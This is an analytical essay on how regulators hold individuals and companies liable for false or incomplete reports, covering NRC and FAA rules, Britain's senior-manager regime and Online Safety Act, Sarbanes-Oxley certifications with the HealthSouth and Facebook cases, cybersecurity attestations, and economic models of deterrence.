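A willful violation of the NRC's regulations can also be a crime. NRC's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) tells staff deciding whether to refer a case to the Justice Department to consider the harm, the person's potential gain and specialized knowledge, and any evidence that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An engineer's expertise may therefore count against her in that decision.

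### The company's separate duty to be accurate

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (Section 50.9) requires information from a licensee or applicant to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that the NRC requires the company to keep. The section does not mention knowledge or intent.

Together, the two sections handle divided knowledge sensibly. If Employees A and B from the earlier conflict-of-interest example worked for a nuclear plant and the conflict was material, the company would have violated section 50.9, but neither employee would have violated section 50.5. The agency could penalize the company for the inaccurate filing without finding that anyone had lied, but it could not discipline anyone for failing to ask the right question.

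The NRC can also cite a company for one worker's dishonesty. In 2024, it cited Southern Nuclear Operating Company under section 50.9 after a senior technician at its Hatch plant falsified radiation and contamination surveys, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report*. Other workers needed accurate surveys to protect themselves. The NRC does not cite a company for information that was accurate when submitted but that later discoveries showed to be wrong.

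Section 50.9 also requires a company to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another reporting rule already covers it. A company violates this duty only if it has itself identified the information as significant. This protects companies from being judged in hindsight, but it also gives managers a reason to put off deciding how serious a problem is.

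### Recent cases against individuals

In 2024, the agency took 73 escalated enforcement actions, its term for the more serious ones, and 14 were against individuals. Thirteen were notices of violation. The other was a three-year ban on a manager at an industrial inspection company who had deliberately told a worker to perform radiography without the required second person present.

The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). By mid-September that year, the NRC had listed ten actions against individuals, all notices of violation. Four cited section 50.5. A fifth cited the parallel rule for radioactive materials, because a hospital's former radiation safety officer had deliberately submitted a spill report with inaccurate survey results. The other five were issued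 to people who had broken the conditions of their own licenses, including a reactor operator who had worked under the influence of alcohol.

None of these 24 people received a ban for giving false information. The NRC does use civil sanctions, as it said it would, but mostly the mildest one, and often against people doing hands-on work. Even with the lower burden of proof, intent is not easy to establish. In 2024, the agency's investigators substantiated willfulness in 9 cases and failed to do so in 41, though some of those 41 allegations were presumably wrong. Low numbers also don't show that the rule fails to deter, since a rule that deterred every violation would produce no cases.

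In June 2026, section 50.5 still had its 1998 wording, even though a May 2025 executive order had required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed several proposals affecting Part 50, which contains both sections. A new optional licensing system for advanced reactors took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It has its own deliberate-misconduct rule, and the eCFR text of that rule expressly includes companies that hold or seek approval for a standard reactor design.

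The agency did change its guidance on enforcement actions involving individuals, in a revised policy that took effect on February 27 (NRC, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) describes two of the changes. One clarifies what staff should do when they discover damaging information about a person's trustworthiness. The other sets out what staff consider before punishing someone who reported a safety concern but also committed deliberate misconduct. The second change matters for people such as a technician who falsified records on a supervisor's orders. He may be the best witness to a wider problem, and he is more likely to come forward if he can predict how the agency will treat him.

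### Aviation: losing the certificate

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can take away the certificates that pilots, mechanics and others need for their work. Its rule on maintenance records, 14 CFR 43.12, forbids anyone to make a fraudulent or intentionally false entry in a required record, or to cause one to be made. Similar rules cover pilots' logbooks, medical applications and the documents that manufacturers use to get aircraft designs approved. In *Hart v. McLucas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that an intentionally false statement must be untrue, material and made with knowledge that it is untrue. The FAA can suspend or revoke the person's certificate, and a pilot whose certificate is revoked generally has to wait a year before applying again. The person can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, where the FAA must show that its allegations are more likely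 true than not. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Congress in 2020 told the FAA to revoke the airline pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes certain false statements about safety-critical information on a manufacturer's behalf. Losing a certificate threatens a company test pilot's career, but these sanctions have little force against a design engineer or executive who doesn't hold one.

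### Britain's senior-manager regime

Unlike the nuclear and aviation rules, which depend on finding a person who knew the truth, the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime can punish an executive who did not know but should have found out. It followed a 2013 report by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime began with banks in March 2016 and has covered most of the financial industry since December 2019. The agencies that run it are the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

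A bank might report more available cash than it has because two departments used different definitions, without anyone lying. The regime applies to the bank's finance chief in five steps, and the first three happen before anything goes wrong.

**Pre-approval.** A bank must apply to the regulators before anyone starts work in a designated senior role. The regulators approve candidates only if they consider them fit and proper for the role, and they can attach conditions. For less senior staff who could cause significant harm, the bank must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. This differs from executive certification, in which an executive vouches for a report.

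The regulators publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities" that a firm must allocate among its senior managers. For banks, one of these is the production and integrity of the firm's financial information and regulatory reporting. The bank gives this responsibility to the finance chief, who is therefore accountable for the accuracy of the reports before they are written.

The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she will be responsible for managing. The bank must submit a new version if her responsibilities change significantly. It must also keep a map of how it divides responsibilities across the firm, which helps the regulators spot gaps between executives' jobs.

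**The duty to take reasonable steps.** When regulators discover that a bank has given them a wrong figure, they can look up which manager was responsible. To hold her liable under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended, they must prove that the bank broke a requirement, that she was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so, and that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. They do not have to prove that she knew the figure was wrong.

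The outcome would depend on how she ran the reporting process. She would have a good defense if she had put competent people in charge, had the definitions checked and followed up on warnings, but a poor one if she had learned of the inconsistency from an internal audit and done nothing. Under its guidance, the FCA also considers whether a manager delegated sensibly and what she knew or ought to have known. It judges her conduct by what was reasonable at the time, without hindsight.

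Parliament originally intended to make the manager prove that she had acted reasonably. Industry critics objected, and a 2016 law put the burden on the regulators, who must prove their case to the civil standard, more likely than not. They can impose an unlimited fine, censure her publicly, suspend or restrict her approval, or ban her from the industry. She can take the case to an independent tribunal. Regulators have brought few cases against senior managers, and the government has been reforming the regime.

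The test concerns the steps the finance chief took, so she has a reason both to investigate and to record that she investigated. Regulators have to determine from the evidence whether she has a useful control or just a file of meeting notes kept in case of trouble, because the rule does not distinguish between the two.

The **conduct rules**, the last part of the regime, apply to nearly everyone at the bank except support staff such as cleaners and caterers. Everyone covered must be "open and cooperative" with regulators. Senior managers must also disclose appropriately any information "of which the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect notice". A person breaches a conduct rule only if they are personally at fault, meaning they acted deliberately or their conduct fell below a reasonable standard.

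The senior managers' rule comes close to a legal duty of candor. Senior managers must disclose what the regulator would expect to hear, even if no form requires it and their answers are literally true. If Cruise had been a British bank, an executive who knew about the dragging could not have relied on "no updates" being technically correct.

Ordinary employees have a narrower duty. Under FCA guidance, they need not report information directly to the regulator unless reporting is part of their job, so an engineer can meet the duty by telling the right colleagues. But an employee who tries to influence a decision not to report, or to obstruct a report, may be treated as one of the people responsible for reporting. This may include a communications manager who edits out bad news, even if her job description doesn't give her that responsibility.

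Knowingly or recklessly giving the financial regulators materially false or misleading information can still be a crime under section 398 of the 2000 act, although the penalty is only a fine.

### Naming a manager under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media services, search engines and some other online services to assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to children. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the act and can demand information. The act makes a named executive personally answerable for the response, and this liability is criminal, unlike liability under the nuclear and financial rules. Ofcom does not approve technology executives or require companies to set out each executive's responsibilities.

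Ofcom starts by sending the company an information notice. It might ask how many child users a service has or how well its moderation software works. The notice can require the company to name a senior manager who may reasonably be expected to be in a position to ensure compliance. The act defines a senior manager as someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the company's relevant activities, or in running them. The company must tell the manager that it has named them, and the notice must explain the possible consequences.

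The company commits an offense if it fails to comply with the notice, knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is false in a material respect, encrypts information to prevent Ofcom from understanding it, or destroys or alters information to keep it from Ofcom. The named manager commits a separate offense by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offense. The manager has a defense if they show that they did not know the company had named them.

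Offenses involving false, encrypted or destroyed information carry up to two years in prison, while failure to comply carries only a fine. The act also makes other company officers liable if they consent to an information offense, connive in it or allow it through neglect, so naming a manager does not protect them.

This design solves part of the divided-knowledge problem. Suppose a company's data team sends Ofcom a count of child users that it knows is far too low. The named manager may be guilty without having known, because the prosecution has to prove only that the company committed the offense and that the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it. If the team made an honest mistake, the company has not committed the false-information offense, so the manager cannot be guilty of failing to prevent it. The act is narrower in this respect than the financial regime, under which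 the finance chief can be liable for an error nobody knew about.

The company still has a civil duty to ensure its answers are accurate in all material respects, much like the duty on nuclear licensees in section 50.9. Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Personal liability also begins only when Ofcom sends a notice. An executive who gives a misleading briefing at a voluntary meeting does not commit this offense. Many of the companies are also abroad, and a British prosecutor would find it difficult to bring to trial a manager who never left the United States. In October 2025, Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring information requests, after 4chan had sued Ofcom in a US court.

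The table compares the rules by the person or company they cover and by what the authorities must prove.

| Rule | Who is covered | Mental state | Burden of proof | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC section 50.5 | Licensees, applicants, contractors and suppliers, and their employees | Deliberate, with knowledge of the violation or inaccuracy | On the NRC: more likely than not | Notice of violation; ban, normally up to five years |
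| NRC section 50.9 | Licensees and applicants | None for inaccurate information | On the NRC: more likely than not | Notice of violation, fine or action against the license |
| FAA falsification rules | Anyone who makes a false entry or causes one | Knowledge that the entry is false | On the FAA: more likely than not | Suspension or loss of certificate |
| UK senior managers' duty | The manager responsible for the activity in which the firm broke a requirement | None; failure to take reasonable steps is enough | On the regulator: more likely than not | Unlimited fine, suspension or ban |
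| UK conduct rules | Nearly all staff, with an added disclosure duty for senior managers | Deliberate or below a reasonable standard | On the regulator: more likely than not | Unlimited fine or ban |
| Online Safety Act, named manager | The senior manager named in response to an Ofcom notice | None for the manager beyond failure to take all reasonable steps; some company offenses require knowledge, recklessness or intent | On the prosecution: beyond a reasonable doubt | Fine; up to two years in prison for the more serious offenses |

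## Executive certifications from Sarbanes-Oxley to technology regulation

An executive certification is a signed statement by an executive that a report is true. Britain's financial rules do not require one, although they do name in advance the executive responsible for a report. The model for most American versions is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to sign two certifications. Regulators have since borrowed the idea for privacy and cybersecurity.

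### What the two officers sign

The section 302 certification appears in every annual and quarterly report. In the statutory text published by FindLaw, each officer certifies that:

- they have reviewed the report
- based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading
- based on their knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects
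- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated them within the past 90 days
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in those controls
- the report says whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

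In the signed certification, the qualifier "based on my knowledge" applies to the statements that the report is accurate and that it presents the company's finances fairly. A chief executive who has never heard of a fake invoice can therefore truthfully certify accounts that include it. The qualifier does not apply to the statements about controls, so she must certify without it that she has designed a system to bring such problems to her attention.

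This partly addresses the problem of divided knowledge. If the robot company's manager had signed something like the section 302 certification, he would also have vouched for a system meant to alert him to the broken wrist. The SEC widened this part of the certification in its rules by adding a new concept, "disclosure controls and procedures", which the two officers must establish and oversee, according to the law firm Dorsey (2002).

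Section 906 created a separate criminal certification, which accompanies each periodic report that contains financial statements. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the SEC's filing requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. The certification itself has no knowledge qualifier, but an officer faces its criminal penalties only for certifying a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer acts willfully.

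The difference between those two levels is probably small in practice, since a finance chief who knows the figures are false will almost always know that signing them is illegal. The section is titled "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its penalties apply only to people who certify, so an officer who doubts the numbers and refuses to sign commits no crime under it.

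### How signatures move through a company

The head of a large company cannot check every figure, so many companies have their managers sign sub-certifications first. When the Association of Finance Professionals surveyed 555 corporate finance officials in 2003, more than two-thirds said they had to certify the information they provided, according to IAS Plus' *Companies requiring "subcertifications" of financial information* (2003). Neither the act nor the SEC's rules require sub-certifications, as the former SEC official Dave Lynn noted in *One More Anniversary* (2022).

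Suppose a factory holds $4 million of parts that no customer wants. Its accountant signs a form for the head of her division, who signs one for the corporate controller, who signs one for the finance chief. The finance chief and the chief executive then sign the section 302 certification. If the accountant's form includes a question about stock unsold for a year, she must either list the parts or lie. Once she lists them, the controller can reduce their value in the accounts before the company files the report.

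The same chain of certifications can also convey no information. Chris Hall, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, said companies commonly copy the section 302 wording and send it down the ranks. The accountant would then be certifying that, to her knowledge, the company's report is not misleading, though she may never have seen the report and may not know that unsold parts affect it. Everyone above her relies on her signature. Five people have then signed statements that are true to their knowledge, and the accounts still value the parts at $4 million. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns of this outcome, in which nobody knows who is ultimately responsible.

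An executive who cares only about her own protection still has some reason to ask specific questions. Prosecutors must prove that she knew the report was wrong, which is harder if her staff assured her in writing that it was right. Lynn points out that more specific assurances make better evidence. But only reassuring answers help her. If the accountant lists the unsold parts, the finance chief can no longer say that she didn't know about them, so she also has a reason to discourage staff from reporting exceptions. Lynn tells companies to check whether they have a plan for an employee who refuses to sign. A company without one probably expects everyone to sign.

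Signing also increases the risk to the subordinate. John Carney, a former head of securities fraud at the Justice Department, told Compliance Week that junior employees could always argue that they had only followed orders, but that the authorities are more likely to pursue someone who signed a false certification on which others relied. The accountant may respond by recounting the parts, asking for vaguer wording, or both.

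Sampath (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the Number* that an officer has little basis for certifying a figure if an AI model produced it and nobody can explain how. Sampath, a consultant who installs finance systems, describes a client whose automated approval process checked payments against set thresholds. Every payment passed, but the underlying data was wrong, and the company overpaid some suppliers and underpaid others. A manager could truthfully have sub-certified that this control was working as designed.

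### HealthSouth and the first trial

The first criminal charge over a false certification involved HealthSouth, an Alabama company that ran surgery centers and rehabilitation hospitals. For years, its accounting staff had used fake entries to fill the gap between real and expected earnings. On August 14, 2002, about two weeks after Sarbanes-Oxley became law, finance chief Weston Smith and others filed a false certification for a report that overstated the company's assets by about $1.5 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003).

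The new law seems to have put pressure on people inside the company. CU Denver Business School (2016) describes Smith as distraught when he realized he had to take personal responsibility for the figures. CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* reports that lower-level workers also balked at continuing the fraud in mid-2002. Smith left the finance job that August and later blew the whistle. This is the best evidence in the case that certification can bring out the truth, though the account of Smith's feelings dates from many years later and shows him in a good light. Smith also took months to come forward, and he signed at least one false report first.

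Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth's founder, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At his trial, all five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers argued that they had committed the fraud without telling him. The jury acquitted him on all 36 counts on June 28, 2005, in what CNN/Money (2005) called the first test case of the certification provision.

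Several lawyers blamed the verdict on the setting, since Scrushy was a well-known local philanthropist on trial in his hometown. The false-certification charge also depended on the other charges. *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) explains that jurors who doubted he had taken part in the fraud were unlikely to find that he had knowingly certified false accounts. His signature proved that he had vouched for the report, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew, as they would have without the new law. A similar defense of ignorance had failed a few months earlier, when a jury convicted Bernard Ebbers, the former head of the telecommunications company WorldCom.

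Scrushy fared worse in civil cases, which do not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. He settled the SEC's fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, and a court later found him liable for $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009).

Smith received 27 months in prison, the longest sentence for any executive in the fraud at that point, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HealthSouth Whistle-Blower Sentenced in Fraud*. His lawyer said he believed Smith would have avoided prison if the jury had convicted Scrushy. An executive comparing Smith's sentence with Scrushy's acquittal might decide that denying knowledge is safer than admitting it. After the acquittal, one white-collar defense lawyer predicted that junior executives would think twice about cooperating.

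### The Facebook certifications

In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 order on user privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and to run a detailed privacy program. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) names Mark Zuckerberg as the principal executive officer for as long as he runs the company. He and the company's designated compliance officers must sign a quarterly certification about the privacy program and an annual one about the whole order.

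In the quarterly certification, the signers state that Facebook has maintained a privacy program that complies with the order "in all material respects" and that Facebook is not aware of any material noncompliance "that has not been corrected or disclosed to the Commission". Because correction alone is enough, if engineers discover a violation in April and fix it in May, Zuckerberg can truthfully sign the certification without mentioning it. A separate rule requires the company to report any confirmed misuse of at least 500 users' data by outside parties in breach of its terms, but the certification does not require it to disclose other problems that it has corrected.

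The order also limits what the signers may rely on. Zuckerberg may use only his own knowledge, sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, and summaries of the company's privacy reviews and incident reports. The order thus builds in sub-certification, which is optional under Sarbanes-Oxley. This arrangement gives him regular information about privacy and a strong defense if the staff below him were wrong.

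The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how much this would achieve. In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, the majority (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) argued that the flow of reports would make it much harder for Zuckerberg to "claim plausible deniability". They warned that a false certification would expose him and the compliance officers to civil and criminal penalties, citing section 1001. Under that statute, though, prosecutors would have to prove he knew the certification was false.

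Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, objected that the order let Facebook decide for itself how much data to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail". He also criticized the settlement for releasing the company's officers and directors from liability for earlier violations of the 2012 order. The signatures therefore created personal exposure only for future statements.

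Other parts of the order partly address Chopra's concern. Facebook must keep documents that call its compliance into question, and an outside assessor must test the program without relying mainly on managers' assertions. In May 2023, the FTC voted 3–0 to begin tightening the order, citing weaknesses the assessor had found. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, went to court to stop the agency, and the dispute was still ongoing in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

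### Cybersecurity in New York and at the Pentagon

New York's financial regulator lets executives admit that their firm does not comply with its cybersecurity rule instead of certifying that it does. The rule, 23 NYCRR 500.17, applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms licensed by the regulator. When it took effect in 2017, firms had to certify compliance every year. A firm with a known weakness could delay its filing, interpret the rule loosely or make a false statement. In 2021, the brokerage National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million to settle with the regulator. It had certified compliance without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

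Under a 2023 amendment, a firm must by April 15 each year either certify that it materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment must identify the sections the firm failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that they have been fixed. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the filing, and the firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

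The second signature comes from the person most likely to know about the weakness, who might otherwise have been a sub-certifier several levels down. The acknowledgment lets that person sign something truthful, but it does not protect the firm from punishment for the violation. The firm therefore still has a reason to decide that a doubtful failure was not "material".

The Pentagon uses certification to check on its contractors between inspections. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, whose requirements have appeared in new contracts since November 2025, sets three levels of protection for sensitive information. At the middle level, a contractor must meet 110 security requirements. Every three years, either the contractor or an accredited outside firm assesses compliance, depending on the contract. A senior "affirming official" must affirm after each assessment,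 and again every year, that the company has implemented the requirements and will maintain them.

The first half of that affirmation consists of factual claims that an inspector can check. The second half is a promise, which is false when made only if the official does not intend to keep it. A false affirmation can lead to a case under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government. The act covers reckless statements as well as knowing ones. It also lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered, which gives an engineer who knows the affirmation is false a financial reason to report it.

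The government can easily test a claim of this kind, as a case from before CMMC shows. The defense contractor MORSECORP reported to the Pentagon a score of 104 for its own security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later told the company that the true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct it for almost a year. The company paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement with the Justice Department.

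### The software attestation that became optional

The federal government tried a similar approach with the software it buys. A 2022 policy required agencies to obtain a signed attestation from the producer before using certain outside software, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published the standard form in March 2024. The producer's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested to a list of development practices, including building the software in secure environments, tracking the origin of its components and using automated tools to look for vulnerabilities. The form included a warning that false information could violate section 1001.

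The Biden administration also wanted to write the attestation into federal procurement rules, but the Trump administration dropped that plan, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the requirement itself. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, gave three reasons for the change:

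- the policy imposed "unproven and burdensome" processes that put compliance ahead of real investment in security
- it diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs
- it ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

Agencies may still choose to use the form. They may also require producers by contract to supply, on request, a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program.

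The first reason is close to the defensive-documentation hypothesis that companies put their effort into being able to sign rather than into being secure. Vought's two-page memo gives no evidence that this happened. It is fair to call the form unproven, but the mandate ended less than two years after the form appeared, so there was little time to find out whether it worked. The bill of materials replaces an executive's word about how the company works with a list that an agency can compare with the software.

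### Facts, processes and conclusions

These certifications share a format, but their signers vouch for different kinds of things.

| Certification | Who signs | What they mainly certify | Room for a truthful signer to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | Facts in the accounts, and a process for gathering them | "Based on my knowledge", for the facts |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | Facts in the accounts, and compliance with filing rules | A crime only if the signer knows the report falls short |
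| Facebook order | Chief executive and compliance officers | A process: the privacy program | Reliance on sub-certifications and summaries |
| 23 NYCRR 500.17 | Highest-ranking executive and security chief | Compliance with listed requirements, or specific failures | "Materially" complied |
| CMMC affirmation | Senior affirming official | Facts about security controls, and a promise to maintain them | The promise concerns the future |
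| Software attestation | Chief executive or authorized employee | A process: development practices | Secure practices can still produce insecure software |

A false certification of fact is the easiest kind to expose. If a finance chief certifies that the company has $300 million in the bank, an investigator can ask the bank. A certification that the company followed a process is harder to check, because the investigator must find out what people did over months and whether the exceptions were serious. A software company can run every required scan and still ship a dangerous flaw, in which case its attestation was true but not very useful.

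None of the six requires an executive to certify that a product is safe. That statement would be the most valuable to the public but also the hardest to prove false, partly because "safe" has no fixed meaning. One engineer may mean that the product meets the industry standard, and another may mean that it is less dangerous than the product it replaces. Unless the regulator defines the term, the signer can choose a meaning that makes the statement true, and a court may find the term too ambiguous to support a charge.

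A numerical definition helps, but accidents are still weak evidence. Suppose an executive certifies that her company's driverless cars will cause no more than one serious crash per 10 million miles on average. The cars then cause one within their first 5 million miles. If the true rate is exactly one per 10 million, the chance of at least one in that distance is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%. The crash hardly shows that her estimate was wrong, let alone that she knew it was wrong when she signed.

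The law also treats opinions differently from facts. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), investors sued a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The speaker can still be liable if she did not hold the opinion, or if leaving out facts about its basis made the statement misleading. But liability for the omission depended on a securities law that covers misleading omissions. Under a law that bans only false statements, like the one in *Thompson*, an executive who sincerely believed her product was safe could probably say so without mentioning that some engineers disagreed, and not be liable.

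A regulator can avoid much of this by also asking the executive to certify the facts behind the conclusion, such as which tests the company ran, what failure rates it found, which planned tests it skipped and whether any of the responsible engineers objected to the release. An investigator could check each answer against the company's test logs and messages.

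## What theory predicts and laboratory experiments show

Detailed questions make a false answer easier to expose, but the executive still has to decide whether to answer them truthfully. Economists have modeled such decisions since the 1960s. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Offenders in his model have ordinary motives but stand to gain or lose different amounts. A government can therefore reduce lying by making punishment either heavier or more likely. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought likelihood mattered more, although none of the prominent theories of crime explained why.

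This is a reason to punish somebody for a false report, but not necessarily the employee. If the company already pays for all the harm its staff cause, it has a strong financial reason to control them itself.

### Why fining the company may not be enough

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that a company often cannot punish an employee severely enough. If it fires him, he may find another job, and if it sues him, it can collect only from assets it can locate. The state can threaten to jail him if he does not pay a fine, which gives him a reason to use up his savings and borrow from relatives.

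They illustrate this with a worker who might cause an accident costing other people $500,000. The chance is 4% if he is careless and 1% if he is careful, and being careful costs him the equivalent of $2,000 in effort. Care is clearly worthwhile for society, since it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The company must pay for any accident, and the worst it can do to the worker is withhold his wage. To attract him, it must offer $32,323, payable only if there is no accident. If he is careful, he can expect

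0.99 × $32,323 − $2,000 = $30,000

If he is careless, he can expect

0.96 × $32,323 = $31,030

He does better by being careless, even though the company is using the heaviest penalty it has.

Now suppose the state also fines him $100,000 if there is an accident. The company has to raise the wage to $33,333 to compensate him for that risk. He still expects $30,000 if he is careful, but only $28,000 if he is careless, so he takes care. The company's total expected cost, including liability for accidents, falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the state subtracts the worker's fine from what the company owes.

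The company in this example welcomes the fine because it does not want the accident. It may, however, want a false report, which could save it from a recall. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, study crimes that benefit the company and that employees commit only because of how the company pays them. They find that punishing employees can still be useful, for example when the company cannot afford a fine large enough to deter it. But such a company also has a reason to protect its employees from the punishment.

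Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay for harm regardless of fault, but punish employees only if they failed to meet a standard of care. Employees would then have a strong reason to meet the standard, because doing so would spare them any punishment. Similarly, under Britain's senior-manager regime, a finance chief who took reasonable steps is not liable for a wrong figure. But courts and regulators make mistakes, and Polinsky and Shavell warn that employees who fear a mistaken finding of negligence may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities. For someone who writes safety reports, excessive care could mean three more reviewers and a page of qualifications, so under their model, liability could lead to defensive documentation as well as candor.

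Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that personal liability is no substitute for company liability. Employees often cannot pay for the harm they cause, and some do not respond rationally to the threat of punishment. A company can often identify the culprit more cheaply than the government can. But if the law automatically punishes a company for whatever its staff did, the company has a reason not to investigate, because anything it finds may be used to convict it. For example, a compliance officer who discovers that last year's filing was false could expose her employer to costly penalties.

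Their preferred solution combines high penalties with large reductions for companies that monitor their staff, investigate problems and report them. A company that did all of this would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If misconduct caused $1 million of harm and the authorities normally detected a quarter of such cases, it would pay $4 million, and a company that kept quiet would pay considerably more. Reporting is then cheaper than silence for the company, but not for an executive who expects to lose her job when the truth comes out.

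### When the company pays the penalty

A fine deters an executive only to the extent that she expects to pay it herself. Many companies promise to cover their executives' legal costs, settlements and fines (indemnification). They also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays many of the same bills. Mullin and Snyder cite a 2002 survey in which 98% of US firms with more than 500 shareholders had this insurance. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, summarizes his 1984 argument that well-funded companies invariably protect their managers in these ways. He concluded that managers' personal liability for ordinary corporate wrongs mainly protects victims of companies that cannot afford to pay.

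State laws forbid this protection for willful criminal misconduct, which should include a conviction under section 1001. But most cases settle without an admission of wrongdoing, and then the insurer can usually pay. Mullin and Snyder describe several settlements in which the SEC prevented this by making defendants agree not to seek reimbursement. They also cite the legal scholar Christopher Stone, who argued in 1980 that companies could get around the ban because they did not have to report indemnification payments to the government.

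A company can pay an executive more in advance for taking the risk and hire her a good lawyer, but it cannot serve her prison sentence or give back the time she loses to an industry ban. A ban or a short prison term may therefore deter an executive who would ignore a large fine. Bans are also much cheaper for the state than prison.

Arlen and Kraakman point out that the state cannot keep increasing prison terms indefinitely, because long sentences for minor offenses seem unjust and the state needs to reserve heavier punishments for worse crimes. If an omission from a safety report carried the same sentence as destroying the test data, an executive who had already left something out would have little to lose by destroying the data too.

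Mullin and Snyder find that banning indemnification altogether is usually inefficient. Because the authorities sometimes punish innocent people, honest companies also need to protect their staff, and a company can bear that risk more easily than an individual can. In their model, a ban burdens honest companies more than criminal ones. The exception is when a ban gives executives, who must then pay their own fines, a reason to testify against the company in return for lower ones. This could matter for false reports, where prosecutors often struggle to find out who knew what. Their general conclusion also assumes that the government can always set fines high enough to deter the crime, which may not be true when lies are hard to detect.

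Protecting managers from personal liability may also make them less defensive. Kraakman cites an argument by the legal scholar Bruce Chapman that managers who face personal liability will "overcomply" to reduce their own risk, at the company's expense. On this view, indemnification weakens the incentive to produce useless paperwork as well as the incentive to tell the truth.

### Candor, lies and vague answers

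In most of these models, a person chooses how careful to be or whether to break the law. An executive answering a regulator's question can tell the truth, lie, or give a vague answer that is hard to call false. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how she might choose.

Suppose candid disclosure would cost her 10, in arbitrary units that include a lost bonus and angry colleagues. A lie costs her nothing unless the regulator discovers it. The chance of discovery is 5% and the personal penalty is 100, so the expected cost of lying is

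0.05 × 100 = 5

At the current penalty, lying is a better choice than candor. If the legislature raises the penalty to 400, the expected penalty for lying rises to 20, and candor becomes the better choice.

But suppose she can also give a vague, heavily documented answer at a cost of 6, mostly for lawyers' fees and staff time. This is cheaper than candor, so she chooses it. The higher penalty has stopped her from lying but has not made her candid, and raising it further would not help. With a penalty of 4,000, a lie would cost 200 and the vague answer would still cost 6.

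There are two remedies. The regulator can make vagueness cost more than 10, or it can bring the cost of candor below 6.

| Situation | Cost of candor | Expected cost of a lie | Cost of a vague answer | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Lie |
| Penalty of 400 | 10 | 20 | 6 | Vague answer |
| Penalty of 400, with vagueness costlier | 10 | 20 | 11 | Candor |
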